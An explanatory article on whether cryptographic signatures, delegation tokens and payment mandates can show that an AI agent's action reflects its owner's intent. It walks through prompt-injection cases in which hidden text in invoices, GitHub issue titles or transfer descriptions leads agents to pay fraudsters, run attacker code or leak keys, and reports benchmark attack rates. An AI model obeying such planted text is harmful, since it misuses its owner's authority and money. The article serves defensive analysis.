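# Signed actions by AI agents and the untraced instructions behind them

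## What happens when an AI agent follows an instruction its owner never gave?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as answering email, editing a company's software or paying bills. Some agents sign their actions with a cryptographic key, so that anyone can later check which key signed an action. The signature does not show whose words led the agent to act. They are usually the owner's, but agents also read web pages, emails and invoices written by strangers, and a sentence in one of these can set off an action just as the owner's request can. The agent then uses the owner's authority for something the owner never asked for.

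### How an agent acts

Agents work in a loop. Software around the model sends it one long text containing standing instructions from whoever set the agent up, the user's request, and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an outside system to do something. For a payment, the call names the payment tool and gives an amount, a reference and an account number. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the call using credentials it holds, then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. Paying a week's invoices may take dozens of rounds, each adding whatever the tools returned, such as an email, the contents of a PDF or a confirmation from the bank.

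Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange the participants in layers. The human user is at the top, followed by the operator who configures the agent and supplies its credentials, then the agent, any sub-agents it starts, and finally the tools. The user and the operator are principals, meaning people or organisations whose authority the agent exercises. Authority passes down through the layers, and text comes back up. For example, an agent needs permission to open an email inbox, but the emails inside were written by people to whom the user has delegated no authority.

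All of this text reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments. Older software had a similar weakness. If a website pastes a visitor's typing straight into a database command, the database will also run any commands the visitor typed, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers fixed this by setting the command in advance, so that the database treats the visitor's text purely as a value. Language models have no equivalent, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train a model to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past the markers, and the paper conjectures that they always will.

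An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in what it reads. For example, "Please quote reference 4471 with your payment" comes from an outsider, but the owner would want the agent to follow it.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although whoever wrote it has no authority to instruct the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea as "indirect prompt injection", when most people assumed that attackers would type to a model directly. The paper showed that an attacker could instead plant the text where a model would later read it. For example, text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, steered Microsoft's Bing Chat when a visitor had the chat sidebar open. The paper also described delivery by email, through shared code and inside images, and compared a model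 processing retrieved text to a computer running any program a stranger gives it.

Wording is a poor test of whether a passage is an injection. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on authority instead: a passage is an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. That statement contains no instruction, but if the agent believes it, the buyer has set the refund. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false story about the damage would count as misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for the buyer's reasons.

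### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run, collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the records.

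Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra licence. The compiler acted for both the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, but had no way to specify which one's authority to use for a particular write. Security engineers took the term "confused deputy" from this story to describe a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority led it to.

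Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The parallel is close. An agent that only summarises invoices does limited harm if it accepts a false one, but the danger is greater if it also has a payment tool. The agent's case is harder in one respect, because outside influence can enter anywhere in the text. Hardy's user had to put a file name in the place meant for file names, so a designer could see where the influence came in.

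### An invoice with new bank details

Arzu Abbasova describes how this can happen with a payment in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. A microbusiness lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay into a new bank account, and the agent follows it. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or personally approved the payment. Abbasova asks who should bear the loss under payment rules that assume a human decision-maker.

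Whether the hidden text counts as an injection depends a good deal on what the owner told the agent. An agent can naturally take the amount owed from an invoice. If its job is to pay the accounts on the business's verified supplier list, the invoice should not determine where the money goes, and the hidden text is clearly an injection. If the owner said only "pay the invoices that come in", the boundary is much less clear, because the owner may have meant the agent to take the account number from the invoice too.

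Suppose the invoice imitates one from a firm that the business really buys from. In an ordinary arrangement the records afterwards would look roughly like this:

| Party | What its records show | What is missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The standing permission, the invoice as it looks on screen, the agent's message that it has paid | Any request to change the supplier's bank details |
| Agent provider | The text sent to the model, each tool call and each result, if the provider keeps full logs | Which passage led the model to choose that account number |
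| Model developer | The model's inputs and outputs, for as long as the developer retains them | Who wrote the invoice, and what the owner had agreed with the supplier |
| Bank | A payment order under valid credentials, with payee, amount and time | The invoice, and the agent's grounds for paying |
| Real supplier | Its own bank details and any bill still unpaid | The false invoice and the payment |
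| Fraudster | The hidden text and the incoming money | The owner's instructions to the agent |

The provider's log is the most useful of these because it contains the hidden text, but that text can be hard to find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and that the full logs are too long and complicated for most people to inspect. An injection can also include an instruction to leave the change out of that reply. The owner might first learn of the problem when the real supplier asks to be paid.

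Abbasova's case is hypothetical, but people are already trying very similar things. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders impersonated a cybersecurity firm, attached invoices for around $88,000, wrote mostly to financial controllers, and included text that an email agent could see but human readers could not. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. An attacker does not need to send a document. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a test customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's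 assistant about recent transactions, the assistant delivered a phishing message.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent to sort its issues, the bug reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found that a title phrased as an instruction made the agent run code of the attacker's choosing, and that the attacker could then obtain the credentials Cline uses to publish new versions of its software. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and it worked every time.

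Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day. The company then told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but staff had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

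Khan calls the bug-sorting agent the most obvious path by which the intruder could have got the token, but does not call it proven. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds some support, listing test issues that the attacker opened and closed on 31 January, while the agent was still active. The same timeline lists Cline's own account as the publisher of the bad release. The entry pointed to the victim because the package registry had received a valid credential and, as registries do, recorded its holder.

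### Measuring attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether agents resist injection. It simulates workplaces with working email, chat, travel and banking tools, and each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the banking tests, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing sixteen user tasks with nine attacker goals gives 144 banking cases, out of 629 cases in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at more than 900. After each test, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

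The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that refuses all work gets the best possible score, zero. AgentDojo therefore also reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and in how many attacked cases it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

The invoice fraud does not fit this scheme well. Most AgentDojo attackers want the agent to do a separate task, and one of the better early defences let the agent use only the tools that the user's task required. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this defence could not help in 17% of their cases, where the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. Paying a false invoice is such a case, because it takes one payment tool and one payment, and only the account number is wrong. Zhang and colleagues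 built 90 cases of this type, in which the attacker corrupts a step that the task needs anyway, and ran them on five models. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with a defence that checks each tool call against a policy.

How hard the attacker tries matters even more. A static test replays a fixed collection of injections, often ones that other researchers wrote against older models. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A program or a person tries a text, sees how the defended agent responds, keeps what worked and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the 12 defences rely only on the wording of the prompt. One marks off text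 by its source, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both. A low figure from a static test is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined fraudster.

Public competitions test models against human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues report one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. A less encouraging result comes from *INFUSE*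 (2026), a benchmark from October, which found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise, averaged across the models it covered. These percentages come from different tasks and attackers, so they can't be compared to show a trend.

These figures also mostly describe single attempts, and attackers can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. In one setting, where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed. An invoice fraudster can repeat an attack by emailing more firms. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, a fraudster who emailed 1,000 firms would collect about five payments of just under £1,000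 each. The true yield could well be smaller, because the competitors could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack, and a fraudster emailing a stranger cannot.

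## What does a valid signature on an agent's action prove?

In the invoice case, the bank received a payment order with valid credentials. The firm could also have its agent sign every payment with a cryptographic key, so that the bank, an auditor or a court could check which key signed the order. Few agents do this yet. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for signed records of delegation, cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Several designs from 2026 would make signing routine.

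### How signing works

Signing starts with a key pair. The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the firm can give to anyone. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. Suppose the message is "Pay £940 to account 12345678". Signing and checking it takes four steps:

1. The software runs the message through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different fingerprint.
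2. The signing algorithm, Sign, combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits.
3. The software sends the message and the signature to the bank.
4. The bank calculates the fingerprint again from the message it received. The checking algorithm, Verify, takes this fingerprint, the signature and the public key, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

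A valid signature is useful only if nobody can produce one without the private key, a property cryptographers call unforgeability. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of security properties for protocol-checking software, defines a signature scheme as unforgeable if, whenever a signature on a message is valid under A's public key, A actually signed that message.

In practice the guarantee is a matter of probability. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, give a bound for signed records. If R is the true record, and an attacker offers a record R′ with a signature σ′, then

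Pr[Verify(R′, σ′) = 1 and R′ ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same fingerprint. Both are practically zero for the standard algorithms.

The usual security test for a signature scheme lets an attacker choose any number of messages for the key holder to sign. The attacker succeeds only by producing a valid signature on a message the key holder never signed. If a fraudster uses prompt injection in an invoice to make an agent sign a payment, the test does not count this as forgery, because the agent signed the message.

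### From a valid signature to a wanted payment

Getting from "this signature verifies" to "the owner wanted this payment" takes a chain of inferences, and each can fail separately.

| Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| This private key signed this exact message | Someone has tampered with the computer that ran the check, or with its list of trusted public keys |
| The key belongs to the firm's agent | The certificate that links the key to a name is wrong, or two parties share the name |
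| The firm's agent was using the key | A thief has copied the key |
| The agent was running the software the firm chose | Malware or a substituted model asked for the signature |
| Anyone who approved the payment saw what the key signed | The screen showed one payment and the key signed another |
| The agent chose the payment because of the firm's instructions | Hidden text in an invoice supplied the account number |
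| The owner wanted this particular payment | The owner gave a broad instruction and never considered this case |

The mathematics of signatures supports only the inference in the top row. The others depend on how people store keys, run software and give instructions. Key theft is a particular worry with agents because an agent that can read files may be able to read its own key. Sambrook and Sovio's *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an email injection took less than five minutes to extract private keys from OpenClaw, the agent that the bad Cline release installed.

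In the invoice case, the firm's own agent requests the signature, running exactly as installed, and nobody steals a key. The chain breaks only at the firm's instructions, because someone else supplied the account number.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of non-repudiation, the property that prevents someone from credibly denying an action. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a particular private key produced a signature, and existing tools achieve it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the action's specific effect. They consider this an open problem because a model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the task a person approved and the agent's tool call, and that reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

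They argue that more cryptography cannot close the gap. They suggest having a person approve consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof needs an instruction precise enough to check. A program can confirm that an account is on a verified supplier list, but the instruction "deal with this week's invoices" contains nothing to compare the account number with.

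A more basic problem is that many organisations cannot always trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could do so in all their systems. At the other organisations, an action may carry a valid credential even though the organisation cannot trace it to any person.

### A complete record of an injected payment

Keita and Homan write mainly about fabricated research results, but they also formally define non-repudiation for agents. The definition starts with a designation, D, a rule specifying which actions must be recorded, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For every action that D covers, the record must contain an entry binding together the acting agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later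 deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

They also require completeness, meaning that no covered action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling an agent to log its own actions would not be enough, because a fault or a dishonest operator could cause the entry to be skipped.

One way to meet the definition is a hash chain. Each entry e_j gets a link

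ℓ_j = Hash(e_j ‖ ℓ_{j−1})

where ‖ means that the software joins the entry to the previous link before hashing. Changing, removing or moving an entry therefore changes the links after it. An independent service signs the opening record, which fixes D in advance, and the final link.

Suppose the firm's agent runs under such a system and D covers all tool calls. One entry records that the agent opened the invoice and received its contents, including the hidden text. The next records a call to the payment tool to send £940 to the fraudster's account, and the bank's confirmation. Another records the agent's message to the owner. The injected payment satisfies the definition in full. The entries name the right agent, give the true inputs and outputs, and are in the right order. No action is missing, and nobody can change the account number later.

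The definition doesn't include the reason for a call. It covers each tool's inputs and outputs but doesn't link the output of one call to the choice of the next. The record would still help an investigator, since it proves that the agent had received the hidden text before it paid. The chain stores only fingerprints of the content, so someone has to keep the invoice itself. The investigator can then check that the saved copy matches the one the agent opened.

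### Moving the key into hardware

A hardware keystore is a device that holds a private key and never releases it. Software sends it a message and gets back a signature. Sambrook and Sovio tested how much this helps when an agent requests the signature. They gave agents three signing tasks and planted four injections in the material the agents read, using a standard attack text from AgentDojo. Two were instructions to get a signature on the wrong document, one was to get an extra signature before the main task, and one was to print the private key. They ran each combination of task and injection four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for a total of 144 attempts.

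The baseline for the signing attacks kept the key in the keystore with all other protections switched off, while the baseline for key theft kept the key in an ordinary file.

| Attacker's goal | Baseline | Successes in baseline | Successes with full protection | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | Key in keystore, no other checks | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 | Comparison with the approved document's hash |
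| Sign an extra document first | Key in keystore, no other checks | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 | Comparison with the approved document's hash |
| Reveal the private key | Key in a readable file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 | No key file to read |

The keystore stopped key theft, but when it was used alone, 18 of the 108 signing attacks still succeeded. These rates do not show how often an ordinary agent would fail, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions. They also left a fourth model out of the totals because it followed only 1 of 48 injections. The main runs used a software emulator of a keystore, though the system also passed its integration tests on a physical security chip.

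The full system adds several checks between the agent and the key. Some verify the agent's identity, restrict its tools and cap the number of signatures in a session. A simple hash comparison stopped the signing attacks. Before the agent reads anything, the operator hashes the approved document and registers the hash through a tool that the agent cannot use. The system then refuses to sign anything with a different hash.

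This works only when the operator knows the document in advance. If the user asks the agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing, the system refers each request to a person. Sambrook and Sovio tested this referral rule against attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Without the rule, the attacks succeeded in 87% of runs on one model and 100% on another. With it, none succeeded. No person took part in the test, which treated unanswered requests as refusals and automatically approved requests in the legitimate tasks. The results therefore show that the system reliably asks for approval, but not whether a busy person would notice the wrong document.

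The system also includes a second language model, which judges whether each signing request fits what the user asked for. This judge blocked all 60 attempts when the attacker substituted `appendix_b.txt` for the `contract.txt` the user had named, but none of 60 when the substitute was called `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. An attacker would choose the plausible name, so Sambrook and Sovio use the judge to reduce the number of approval requests and do not rely on it for security.

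They suggest that the advance check could also protect payments if the operator fixes the amount and the recipient before the agent reads an invoice. For a regular supplier, the firm could fix the recipient because it already has the bank details, but the amount usually comes from the invoice. A new supplier's account number usually does too, so someone has to check it.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) also keep the key away from the agent, but they claim more for the signatures. A trusted component called the kernel holds the key, typically with hardware protection, and signs an entry for each tool call, message, delegation or payment. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one. They conclude that a valid entry shows that the named agent performed the action, and that anyone disputing this must claim that the kernel was compromised.

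That conclusion holds for the agent but not for its owner. Zou and colleagues' analysis allows an attacker to control the agent's logic, for example by prompt injection, and assumes that the kernel never signs anything without authorisation. An agent with permission to pay invoices under £1,000 is authorised to pay £940, so the kernel would sign the fraudulent payment. It would refuse £5,000, which limits the damage. They acknowledge the problem by placing misuse of authorised powers through prompt injection outside the protocol's scope. *InterSAGE* is a design paper without experiments, but Sambrook and Sovio's baseline suggests what to expect when a key is protected but nothing checks what it signs. Combining the two designs could be useful, because Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does not protect its own audit log against tampering.

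### The same gap before AI agents

McCullagh and Caelli described this problem for ordinary digital signatures in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000). They pointed out that cryptographers and lawyers meant different things by "non-repudiation". For cryptographers, it meant proof of a message's origin and integrity that any third party could check. In law, people could always repudiate a signature if it was forged, or if it was genuine but obtained by fraud or undue influence. An injected payment is closer to a genuine signature obtained by fraud, except that the fraudster has deceived the software and not the person.

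A witness to a paper signature watches the person sign. McCullagh and Caelli noted that checking a digital signature happens afterwards and shows only that someone used the signing key. Their remedy was to have people sign on computers whose security independent evaluators had examined. This would address malware and stolen keys but do little about prompt injection, since the agent's software can work as designed and still follow instructions in a stranger's text.

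In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) asked, "Who is using my key?" In academic cryptography, they wrote, non-repudiation meant that nobody could break the algorithm and forge a signature. Companies selling signature systems had turned this into the claim that a key's owner is responsible for everything the key signs, even if a virus did the signing. Ellison and Schneier also asked whether an infected computer could get a secure device to sign something its owner did not intend. Sambrook and Sovio's baseline shows that this can happen with agents, and that the attacker does not need to infect the computer.

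Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) was still criticising engineers and e-signature vendors for the broader claim, which is now made about AI agents too. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding agents' actions to their owners cryptographically to create "non-repudiable liability". Its list of threats includes owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did, but not a genuine agent misled by a stranger's text, whose owner could truthfully say that they never asked for the payment.

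A person who holds the key and intends to sign can still sign the wrong thing, because whoever controls the software between the screen and the key can show one document and submit another for signing. Security engineers call the missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign", and Ellison and Schneier included the attack in their list of weak points.

On 21 February 2025, attackers used valid signatures to steal more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The money was in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. Bybit managed these approvals with software from another company, Safe{Wallet}, and the attackers had compromised the machine of one of that company's developers. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*,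 they altered the code behind the approval screen, for Bybit's wallets only, so that the signers saw a routine transfer. The devices that held the signers' keys received a different transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that this transaction carried three valid signatures and replaced the program controlling the wallet with a malicious one.

In the Bybit theft, the signers' keys were in hardware, and requiring three approvals did not help because the approval software showed every signer the same false transfer. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers also approved the transaction without checking its full details on their devices. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers calculate the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it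 with the hash on the device.

If the microbusiness's owner had to approve the agent's payments, the owner could make a similar mistake. An approval screen might show the supplier's familiar name next to the fraudster's account number. Comparing hashes would not help, because the key would sign the same payment the screen showed. The owner would need to compare the account number with bank details from somewhere other than the invoice.

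### What signatures do well

Signatures are still good evidence of whether someone has changed a record. If the agent's provider deleted the entry showing that the agent had opened the false invoice, the hash chain would no longer match the signed final link. That evidence depends on who holds the signing key. For research results, Keita and Homan require that the author of a record not hold the key, since the author could otherwise write and sign a false record. The same reasoning applies to a provider that keeps its own agent's logs.

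*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the service that receives a request signs a receipt. In the invoice case, the bank would sign a receipt showing the account it had paid. Someone who controlled the agent, or the company running it, could not forge this receipt without the bank's key. If a thief stole that key, forged receipts would pass only if they entered the log between the theft and the date from which the key was declared invalid.

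Signatures also keep out impostors. If a fraudster sent the bank a payment order in the firm's name without the agent's key, the order would fail the check. If the supplier signed its invoices and the firm accepted only signed ones, the imitation invoice would fail too, unless the fraudster had taken over the supplier's key.

The same evidence can protect people from blame for what someone else's agent did. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system that China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system links an action to an agent and, separately, the agent to a verified person or organisation. One aim is to make it hard to attribute an agent to the wrong party. If a bank accepted only signed orders, a firm wrongly accused of making a payment could point out that the order did not carry its agent's signature. He,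 Shan and colleagues add that the person or organisation linked to an agent is not always the responsible one, because someone can register an agent in the name of a front person who has no real part in what it does.

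## Can signed delegations and signed prompts show what the user wanted?

An agent signs a payment after it has chosen the payee. Several recent designs add an earlier signature, made when the owner gives permission. This produces a delegation record, a signed statement of who authorised which agent to do what, within which limits. If the small firm's owner had signed one, the bank could have compared the £940 payment with what the owner had permitted. Whether that would have stopped the fraud depends on what the permission specified and who checked it.

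### Human Delegation Provenance

Agents often pass work to one another. The firm's accounts agent might read the invoices and hand each payment to a second agent that has the bank tool. The second agent then needs a way to tell that a person started the chain. *HDP* proposes a protocol, Human Delegation Provenance, that gives the second agent a token, a small signed file that travels with the task.

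Software acting for the owner, called the issuer, creates the first token and signs it. The token contains:

- a header with a unique number, an expiry time (24 hours after issue by default) and an identifier for the current session
- the principal, in this case the owner, under an email address or an arbitrary code
- the scope, which includes a free-text statement of what the owner authorised, a sensitivity level for the data and, optionally, a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of hand-offs
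- an empty list, to which each agent adds an entry when it takes on the task

Each entry, called a hop, gives the agent's identifier, the time and a short summary of what the agent intends to do. The signature on a hop also covers everything before it. If σ₀ is the signature on the first token and h_n is the nth hop, then

σ_n = Sign(σ₀, h₁, σ₁, …, h_{n−1}, σ_{n−1}, h_n)

Changing a hop, or removing one from the middle, invalidates every hop after it, as in a hash chain. The end of the chain is less protected, because the chain is still valid without its last hop.

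The receiving agent's software can verify the token without a network connection. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. It makes seven checks and rejects the token at the first failure:

1. The software supports the token's protocol version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The issuer's signature on the first token is valid.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or repeats.
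5. Every hop's signature is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the owner allowed.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

Because the scheme works offline, it has no central list of cancelled permissions. If the owner changes their mind, the token stays valid until it expires or the session ends. A competing draft, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to check such a list before every action.

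In version 0.1 of the protocol, the issuer's key signs every hop. A valid hop therefore proves that the issuer recorded it, but not that the named agent wrote it. Version 0.2 should give each agent its own key.

*HDP* makes limited claims about prompt injection. If hidden text leads an agent to act outside the chain, an auditor can notice the missing hop, and an attacker without the issuer's key cannot forge one. But the protocol cannot detect a misled agent that adds a genuine hop with a misleading summary. It also leaves other software to judge whether an action fits the scope. In the invoice case, the payment agent could write a summary that is not misleading, such as "pay supplier invoice, £940", and the token would pass all seven checks.

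### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further, because other companies' software checks the user's limits before any money moves. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, as a basis for standards on purchases by agents. The current version, 0.2, uses two kinds of signed permission, which the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payee, amount and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money, such as the merchant's payment processor and the digital wallet that supplies the card details.

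Each mandate can be closed, authorising one specific purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to choose. Older articles use the names from the protocol's first version, which PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported as intent, cart and payment mandates.

Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes and stays to approve the purchase. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout file listing the items and the price. The agent then drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The user reads the details on this screen and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates. Each mandate contains the hash of the merchant's checkout file, so nobody can reuse either mandate for a different purchase.

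If the user wants the agent to complete the purchase on its own, they approve open mandates in advance, such as "these shoes, from this shop, for less than $100". The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to compare the purchase with each limit.

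| Record | Who signs it when the user is present | Who signs it when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout file with items and price | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates (limits) | Not needed | User, through the trusted surface |
| Closed mandates (this purchase) | User, through the trusted surface | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and its payment processor | Merchant and its payment processor |

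AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign in place of the user, with the company's own key, after the user consents on the company's screen. The merchant then relies on the company's word that the user agreed. If the user later disputes this with the company, the main evidence will be something the company signed.

When the user is present, AP2 comes fairly close to intent non-repudiation because the user has approved the specific purchase. According to Google Cloud's recap of a discussion about AP2, a user who wanted teal shoes but approved blue ones is responsible for the mistake. However, the signature cannot show that the user looked carefully at the colour. When the user is absent, the signature proves only that they accepted the limits, because no person saw the purchase before it went through.

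AP2's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the limits to cap the damage. An injection on a shopping page might make the agent choose a worse pair of shoes, but it should not be able to make the agent spend more than $100 or buy from another shop. In published tests, researchers used injected text to change a working AP2 shopping agent's product rankings and extract users' data. Mandates do little against either attack, because the agent ranks products before it presents a mandate, and leaking data does not require a purchase.

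Open mandates are also vulnerable before the user signs them, because the agent drafts them. If the agent has already read hostile text, an attacker may have influenced their limits, and the user has to notice this on the trusted surface.

### The false invoice under a broad mandate

AP2's designers built it for shopping. The first version focused on cards, with bank transfers planned for later. But suppose the firm's bank adapts it for invoices, and the owner signs an open mandate to "pay supplier invoices below £1,000". The false invoice arrives, and the agent reads the hidden text and prepares a payment of £940. The bank then makes its checks:

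1. The owner's signature on the open mandate is valid, and the mandate has not expired.
2. The agent's signature on the closed mandate is valid, and its key is the one in the open mandate.
3. The closed mandate contains the hash of a bill that the payee has signed. The fraudster could sign the bill with a key of their own, because the mandate does not list the suppliers whose keys the bank should accept.
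4. The amount is below £1,000.

Every signature verifies, and the bank pays the fraudster. Only the word "supplier" in the mandate rules out this payment, and the bank cannot check whether the payee is one. The owner could set a budget across several payments, which is another of AP2's standard limits. A budget of £5,000 would cap the total loss from a series of false invoices at that amount.

Surapani and colleagues describe two separate graphs that help explain the failure. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where information came from and where it can flow. They argue that a system should consult both whenever an agent calls a tool. The owner's mandate and the agent's signature document the delegation graph, which has no faults in this case. The account number came from the invoice, so the problem appears only in the provenance graph.

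### Narrowing the mandate to verified accounts

The owner could instead allow payments only to bank accounts that someone at the firm has verified, for example by phoning the supplier on a known number. AP2's standard list of permitted payees would not be enough, because it has no field for a bank account. It lists each payee's identifier, name and optionally website, all of which an imitation invoice could copy. However, developers can define new kinds of limit, such as one on account numbers. A bank could not ignore this limit, because AP2 requires any company that does not recognise a limit to treat it as failed.

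With this limit in place, the bank refuses the fraudster's account whatever the agent has read. The protection does not depend on the model resisting the injection, but it has a cost in flexibility:

| What arrives | Result under the broad mandate | Result with verified accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Real invoice, usual account | Supplier gets the money | Supplier gets the money |
| Imitation invoice, new account | Fraudster gets the money | Bank refuses |
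| Real invoice after the supplier changes banks | Supplier gets the money | Bank refuses until someone verifies the account |
| First invoice from a new supplier | Supplier gets the money | Bank refuses until someone verifies the account |
| False invoice for a real supplier's usual account | Real supplier gets money it is not owed | Real supplier gets money it is not owed |

The second, third and fourth cases can look identical to the bank because, in each, an agent with a valid mandate is trying to pay an account that the firm has not used before. No rule about the payment alone can separate them, so someone has to get information from outside the invoice. It also matters who can change the list. If the agent can update suppliers' details when it receives an email, the fraudster can first email "new bank details" and then send an ordinary-looking invoice.

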